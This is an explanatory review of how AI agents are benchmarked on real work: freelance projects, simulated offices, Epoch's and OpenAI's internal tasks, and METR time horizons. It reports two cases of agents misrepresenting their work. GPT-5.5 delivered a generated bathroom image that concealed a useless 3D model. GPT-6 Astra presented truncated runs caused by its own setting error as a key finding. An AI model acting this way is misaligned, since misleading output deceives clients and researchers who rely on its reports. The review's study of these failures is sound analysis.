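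For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom along with a 3D model. The picture came from an image generator and did not show the model, which was misshapen and had no surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, but a builder would have found the model useless.

On the Remote Labor Index, AI is no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer. It still fails at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finishes in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. In November, Welingelichte Kringen still listed sound, images, reports and data among AI's strengths, and projects with many files that must fit together among its main weaknesses.

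### Better models or a better setup?

The models tested in July also had far more time and larger budgets than the first ones. In 2025, computer-use sessions ended by default after an hour. Each project had a budget of $30, but no agent reached it, and the average spend was $2.34. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

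It also replaced most of the earlier scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI offer customers, and let the models click and type in desktop programs. Each model could use more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one.

The Center for AI Safety also found it especially useful to add a separate critic agent, which opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The original agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. This addresses the weakness that Mazeika and colleagues identified in 2025. It also explains how a larger budget can help, since the first agents stopped long before spending $30.

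Separating the effect of the models from that of the setup would require testing old and new models in both the old and the new setup, on the same projects, and nobody has published such runs. Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% in the old setup, and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new one. If, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 7% in the new setup and Opus 4.8 scored 5% in the old one, the new setup would add about 3 percentage points and the newer model about 1. Researchers could also switch off the critic or restore the one-hour limit to measure how much each change contributes.

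Part of the gain might depend on both the model and the new setup. A weak model may be unable to fix the faults that a critic finds, in which case the setup would help only stronger models. A difference of three points is also only about seven projects, which is small compared with the sampling error, so researchers would need to repeat the runs.

Existing scores allow a rough guess at how much the setup contributed. The score doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, when both the model and the setup changed. If the setup caused all of that increase and helped other models in the same proportion, it would account for a factor of two in the total increase of more than 16-fold, and better models for roughly a factor of eight.

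Comparisons within the newer setup support the same conclusion. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8, although its larger budget may have helped. The jump from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 is harder to interpret. Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents in the November ranking had up to 24 hours and a budget for each project, but doesn't give the amount. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces lower prices for the new version, so the same budget would buy more work.

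Whether the model or the software around it improved matters little to clients but more to forecasters, because testers can benefit only once from raising the time limit from one hour to 24. Cost also matters. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project in July, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in fees, more than the average freelancer's price of $633. Actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most projects would not reach it.

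### Why an automated judge failed

Grading one model took people roughly 90 to 140 hours in 2025, at 11.4 minutes per verdict and two or three verdicts per project. This slows down testing, and better work takes longer to check, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. The judge is an agent that opens the AI's and the freelancer's versions of a project in the relevant applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

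The researchers set the judge's pass mark using four earlier models, so that it accepted about 3% of their work, close to the human graders' 3.3%. They then applied the same pass mark to two newer models:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and the human graders accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong by the human standard. By the judge's count, GPT-5.5 would have scored higher than the 15.8% that human graders gave Fable 5. Yet the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This gives some support to using AI judges to rank models, as Artificial Analysis does with GDPval-AA, but not to using them to estimate how much work is good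 enough to accept.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that the judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. A judge has to open the project and inspect the 3D model to catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, and agents are still poor at using 3D software. The pass mark also came from older work, much of which had obvious faults, so it was a poor guide to work that looks good on the surface.

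The critic may also have contributed. In July, agents revised their work until another AI found no more problems, which could have removed the faults an AI judge notices and left those only a person would catch. The researchers could test this by having the judge grade the same models' work with and without the critic.

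## Tests that recreate a workplace or use an organisation's own tasks

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files each task needs, whereas an office worker often has to search for them on a shared drive that also holds old drafts and other people's projects. Each task is also a single request, with no colleagues involved. For these reasons, Brand and Burnham, in their February 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, expect high scores to lead to workers delegating tasks to AI rather than being replaced by it. They see the lack of irrelevant files as less of a problem in the Remote Labor Index, because a freelancer with a new client has little background material to search through anyway.

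The third benchmark in their review, APEX-Agents, puts some of the clutter back:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grading | Experts compare the work with a professional's | An AI model applies a rubric | Experts compare the work with a professional's |
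| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The three scores are not directly comparable because each benchmark defines success differently. In APEX-Agents, for example, an answer must meet every item on a rubric. The hours a task takes are also a poor guide to what it is worth. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the average project in the Remote Labor Index.

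### APEX-Agents: an imitation office

The files in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) come from role play. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers took parts such as partner and associate and spent five to ten days on a made-up project, with one expert playing the customer. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. The researchers saved the results of each project as a "world". The 33 worlds have an average of 166 files each, along with programs for mail, chat, calendars and documents. Brand and Burnham note that the worlds include duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task, though they can't say how closely this matches a real office.

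Professionals then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each of the three professions. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under EU privacy law. The file system holds the facts of the breach and articles on the law, but also papers on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside the EU. In another task, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from the annual accounts, and reply with one number. In 88% of the tasks, the answer is only a message. The three best agents scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower on the tasks that require a file.

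The task writers could test drafts on leading models and revise them, which tends to select tasks that are hard for AI. The scores may therefore understate how often an agent would succeed at ordinary requests in these professions. The tasks can be completed, however. Experts who had not written them worked through 96, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task, and found minor problems in a tenth of them, which the researchers fixed.

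Each task has a rubric of one to ten items, four on average, and every item is essential. Google's Gemini 3 Flash grades each item separately. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts, which makes it much more reliable than the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, probably because checking a reply for a particular figure or legal conclusion is much easier than deciding whether a 3D model looks professional. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models tested, but it wrongly passed only one item in the 84 verdicts on its own work, about the same rate as for other models.

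Each agent attempted every task eight times, so Vidgen and colleagues could score the same work in four ways:

| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of rubric items met | 39.5% | 38.7% | 34.8% |
| Meets every item on a single attempt | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| Meets every item at least once in eight attempts | 36.7% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Meets every item on all eight attempts | 13.4% | 11.0% | 8.8% |

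The second row is the official score. The third row, where GPT-5.2 leads, might matter more to someone who can easily check the answers. Anyone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised needs the fourth row, and by that measure the best agent was dependable on about one task in seven.

The 30% in Brand and Burnham's review is Claude Opus 4.6's score, which is a poor guide to what AI can do now because it predates GPT-5.5 and all the Fable models. Newer scores will also be hard to compare with it. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that office agents use, notes that models on the public leaderboard run at maximum reasoning effort and on the latest version of the environment, which has included extra financial data services since July. Brand and Burnham suspected that the original scaffold was limiting models by making them manage 79 tools, many of them just wrappers around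 standard programming libraries. A better scaffold could therefore raise scores even if the models did not improve. Leaked answers could also raise scores, because Vidgen and colleagues published every task, rubric and model answer.

Vidgen and colleagues also surveyed 227 bankers, analysts, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. Core professional work took up 47% of it, and the rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent with a perfect score would therefore have mastered tasks modeled on less than half of the working week.

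### Agents' Last Exam: more industries, stricter checks

Banking, consulting and law are a small part of office work. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers much more of it, with over 1,000 tasks that the researchers developed with more than 250 industry experts. They used the US government's classification of occupations to choose 55 fields in 13 groups of industries, leaving out physical work. The paper argues that good benchmark results have not led to much economically meaningful use of AI in many professions, largely because the usual benchmarks don't measure sustained performance on valuable work. Slow adoption by firms is another possible reason.

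According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the benchmark uses fixed rules to decide whether an agent has succeeded. This avoids the cost of human graders and the blind spots of AI judges, but it limits the test to work with a checkable outcome. The test therefore reveals little about whether a design looks professional or an argument is persuasive. The benchmark reports a pass rate for tasks completed in full and a score that gives partial credit.

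In June 2026 the best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 26.2% of tasks, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). In the benchmark's hardest tier, the average pass rate across common combinations was below 1%.

By November the leading models appeared to be GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two that OpenAI chose to compare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable on the partial-credit measure, at about 5% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat the earlier GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points for less than a third of the cost. The saving may matter more to a business than the extra points. A lead in partial credit also doesn't show how many more tasks GPT-6.2 Astra finished.

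Astra's result covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been at work. The omission is unlikely to explain the gap. To draw level over all 122 tasks, Fable would have needed to score about 75 points higher on those nine than it averaged on the others:

5.5 × 122 / 9 ≈ 75

Comparisons over time are less reliable because the researchers keep adding tasks as new industries join. Outsiders also can't check all the tasks and answers. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which presents a rival office-work test, notes that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam either release only some of their tasks or restrict access to the reference answers.

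Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, and that many tasks are not worth the price of a top model. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find out where the most expensive models are worth paying for, but a bad way to estimate how much of the economy's work AI can do, because fields where AI has had little effect still employ people.

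### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Realistic tasks can also come from work that an organisation already does. In October 2026, for the first of its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks based on its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas the tasks covered: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

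Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met an average of 65% of the rubric items Epoch would apply to an employee's. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could generate too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it and based further research on a false result.

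Fable 5.1 went wrong more visibly on the graphic design task. It had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from, but it packed so much into its chart that the point was hard to see. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same assignment.

Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has now partly automated chart-making in its daily work. This is one of the few cases in which an organisation measured an AI capability and then reported adopting it.

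Dropping solved tasks also lowers the published results. If all tasks count equally, adding to the 11 a task that a model does perfectly would raise the average score from 65% to about 68%, and the share of work rated acceptable from none to one in 12. AI can keep failing indefinitely on a test that always drops the tasks it has mastered, even while it takes over more of the organisation's work.

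In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with six models, none of which met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 had by then reached an automation rate of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so its success on self-contained freelance projects did not carry over to this workplace.

The evidence comes from 11 tasks at one small research organisation, which set its own standard. The rule against human help also makes the test harsher than a real job, where a new employee could have asked whether 22% missing answers looked right, or shown the designer a draft.

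### Partial credit and full acceptance

A score of 65% does not necessarily mean that about two-thirds of the work is done. For example, suppose three agents each produce ten deliverables, each graded on a ten-item rubric, and the client accepts only deliverables that meet all ten items.

| Agent | Items met | Partial-credit score | Deliverables accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 on five deliverables, 7 on the other five | 65% | 0 of 10 |
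| B | 10 on six deliverables, 5 on one, none on three | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| C | 9 on every deliverable | 90% | 0 of 10 |

Agents A and B have the same score, although A has finished nothing and B has finished most of the work. Agent C has also finished nothing, but its score is much higher than both.

Epoch's leading models resemble agent A. The models on APEX-Agents were more like agent B, as its two main measures show when combined. Gemini 3 Flash met every item on 24% of attempts and 39.5% of items overall. The successful attempts account for 24 of those 39.5 points, which leaves 15.5 points for the 76% of attempts that failed:

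15.5 / 76 ≈ 0.20

Unsuccessful attempts therefore met only about a fifth of the items on average. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern.

The two kinds of failure create different work for people. With agent B, someone has to find the six good deliverables and redo the other four, while with agent A, someone has to go through all ten and repair 35 faults. Repairing agent A's output may still be quicker than starting from scratch, and Hong and colleagues agree that imperfect output can be useful, but a person has to stay involved in every deliverable.

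Partial-credit scoring usually gives every item equal weight, which can hide the most serious faults. Astra might lose only an item or two on a rubric for misreading its pilot experiment, although the misreading makes its main finding wrong. Some tests penalise serious faults more heavily. On the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, a submission scores zero if it contains even one material factual error, such as an invented citation.

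The full-acceptance rate can stay at zero through a long period of real improvement. If agent A improved to agent C's level, its acceptance rate would not change. If agent C then learned to fix its one recurring fault, its partial-credit score would rise by 10 points and its acceptance rate would jump from 0% to 100%. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects of AI to grow as more tasks reach full acceptance, as chart-making did at Epoch. A forecaster who watched only acceptance rates would get little warning of these effects.

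### OpenAI counts its agents' finished research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks given to them by its own researchers without help. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more, for technical questions and for building environments, from the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

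| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low figures for coding seem inconsistent with Epoch's finding that models are best at well-defined work such as coding. The difference may arise because code that serves models to millions of users has to fit into a large existing system, while Epoch's tasks included small interactive tools.

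OpenAI is measuring its own product, and it benefits commercially from signs of rapid progress, but its report includes weak results as well as strong ones. OpenAI also wants governments to require AI companies to report such figures, which would let outsiders compare figures across companies.

A bigger difficulty is that the tasks are not fixed. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code for the systems that run models, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the work, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring's share would have to grow by about 43 points to explain the whole 23-point rise, so some of the rise probably reflects real improvement. The change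 in tasks could also hide improvement, if researchers give the agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more.

It is also unclear what counts as complete. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people need a lot of time to correct. If OpenAI missed some of these mistakes in its estimate, its success rate overstates the share of work that researchers could use without changes.

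Agents did much worse in an outside test of longer, less defined research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and others at Princeton gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' original authors rejected both agent-written versions. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' versions and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents failed mainly at choosing what to pursue and when to change course, which someone at OpenAI has usually decided before handing over a three-hour task.

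OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labor in their own work. According to ixbt.com, post-training and safety researchers said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and models helped carry them out. Some researchers in pre-training, the first stage of building a model, said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one credited it with important insights. Another claimed to still be the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

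## Time horizons: measuring AI by the length of task it can finish

OpenAI sorts its research tasks by how long they would take a person, and its agents succeed less often on the longer ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same pattern to measure AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can finish at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, so the same scale can cover a 2019 model that could do a few seconds of human work and a model that can do days of it.

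### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every result.

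The researchers timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times. Counting only successes makes hard tasks look too short, and people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more. A later study, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), corrects for this by treating a low human success rate as a sign of a harder task.

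Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

Take an invented model with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms so that log t rises by one each time the task doubles in length. Its chance of success on a four-hour task is:

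σ(0.6 × (1 − 2)) = σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.35

| Time the task takes a person | Invented model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The model's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, five times shorter than its 50% horizon. This is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

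*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR may find larger gaps partly because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. For example, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

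Many business uses need much higher reliability than 80%. The hypothetical model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on its own. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

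### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). They trusted this pace more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196.5 days. The estimate since 2023 fell from 165.3 days to 130.8, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

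METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table combines this estimate with Kwa and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 and o3, The Decoder's for Opus 4.5, and the rest from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

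| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, or one every 4.3 months over the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have reached only about 12 hours.

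How much harder a task becomes for AI when its human completion time grows tenfold depends on the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, which may have exaggerated their progress in 2023 and 2024. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because o3 and its successors were already past that range.

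### Running out of long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, few such tasks remained. METR researcher Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

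Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the interval's width depends largely on the tasks a model completes about half the time, and that there were too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. Cotra adds that METR's times for long tasks are more often estimates than measurements.

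Choices in the analysis also matter more when tasks are scarce. In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. In a February progress report, METR called the expanded task set nearly saturated, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

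The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. One difficulty is that timing three people on one month-long task would take about 500 hours, a fifth of all the human time in the original study. Researchers can't avoid this by joining short tasks together, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

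METR has also tried measuring progress in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent can achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, where people's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300 for six AI models. The measure counts partial progress and needs no pass mark, but METR has so far applied it to only one project and considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

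### When could AI finish a month of work?

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to estimate when AI could finish tasks that take people a month, or about 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often become productive after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might likewise be able to learn how an organization works. Their central estimate was mid-2029, or sometime in 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

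The calculation needs only a starting point and a doubling time. From GPT-6 Astra's working week of about 40 hours, the number of doublings to a month is:

log₂(167 / 40) ≈ 2.1

If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, reaching a month at that level takes another 2.3 doublings. Counting from November 2026, the dates are:

| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
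|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% | 4.4 | May 2028 | June 2029 |

The choice of doubling time changes the date for 50% success by about half a year. In April 2025, starting from o3's 110 minutes, it changed the date by more than a year and a half, because AI was 6.5 doublings away from the target. The starting point matters more now. If Astra's true horizon is 20 hours, every date in the table is four or seven months later, depending on the doubling time. Changing the required success rate moves the date more than changing the doubling time or the starting point.

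These dates apply to software tasks like METR's. Kwa and colleagues stress that their error margins leave out most of the uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work.

### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Even in software, a program that passes automated tests may not be good enough to use. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared code project, also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. In follow-up work, METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

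A rejection rate like this could leave a model with no 50% time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the invented model's passing work at every length, they would accept 25% of its two-hour tasks and 43% of its 15-minute tasks, and its acceptance rate would stay below 50% however short the task. This measure may understate the model's usefulness, since some rejected changes need only a small repair and maintainers reject people's work too. Measuring how long the repairs take requires experiments on developers' speed, which METR has also run.

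Maintainers know their projects, unlike the people METR timed. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this familiarity on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour time horizon could therefore correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of an experienced maintainer's work. METR advises readers to treat the times as those of a new employee or freelancer.

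Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Among other objections, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of METR's tasks involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Automatic scoring also leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible judgment. These are good reasons not to treat a time horizon as a measure of job automation, and METR rejects that interpretation too. But the increase from two seconds to a working week is still strong evidence of progress on well-specified software tasks.

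### Why the method fails on freelance projects

A time horizon makes sense only if models succeed less often as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, their success rates are flat or slightly higher on the longer projects. The Center for AI Safety therefore concluded that the method fits the data poorly and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

A time-horizon estimate can go wrong when a model does better on longer tasks. Suppose a model completes 15% of two-hour projects and 17% of 30-hour projects. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% only at projects that would take a person more than ten billion years, and it continues to rise for longer projects.

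The results differ partly because the Remote Labor Index mixes many kinds of work, some of which are hard for AI even when the project is short. Length might still predict difficulty within one kind of work, such as 3D modeling. METR's tasks also cover a far wider range of lengths, from about a second to 30 hours, so the effect of length is easier to see. Even in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that length had almost no effect between two and 30 minutes.

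The result is consistent with the trend in software, but it means that a time horizon of a working week in software doesn't show that AI can do a week of architectural drawing or video editing. Before applying the trend to another kind of work, forecasters have to check that longer tasks there are harder for AI, then measure the time horizon separately.

### Is messier work behind, or falling further behind?

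METR has looked for similar trends outside its own tasks. Many benchmarks publish only an overall success rate, so METR developed a way to estimate a time horizon from that rate and the time humans take to complete the tasks. On METR's own tasks, these estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's results. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

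Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or its environment kept changing. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds elsewhere, progress on messier work lags progress on cleaner work by a roughly constant delay. If time horizons double every four months, a horizon ten times shorter means a delay of about 13 months.

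Progress may also be slower on work that is hard to check. AI companies train models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest when a computer can verify them. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, but models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

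Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's time horizon on real work is falling further behind METR's trend. Using data on tasks inside AI companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

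OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough check. A logistic curve through the middle of each range gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon supports Naam, but the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they extend a curve based on tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Each of the two curves rests on only two points, and OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents different tasks in October than in March.

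OpenAI's 50% time horizon in October was about one-eighteenth of the working week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI bases its times on researchers who know the company's code, their familiarity with it could alone explain much of the gap, since METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

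## Evidence from AI in use: output, employment and productivity

If benchmark gains carry over to real work, people who use AI should produce more, employers should need fewer people for some jobs, and output per hour should eventually rise across the economy. Randomized experiments isolate AI's effect most reliably, but they usually cover a few dozen people and one task. Company records and payrolls cover far more people, but they make it harder to tell what caused a change. National statistics cover everyone, but they combine AI's effect with everything else that affected the economy in the same quarter.

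### METR's trials of single tasks

The best evidence comes from software development, because developers took up AI early and their tools record much of their work. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to speed them up.

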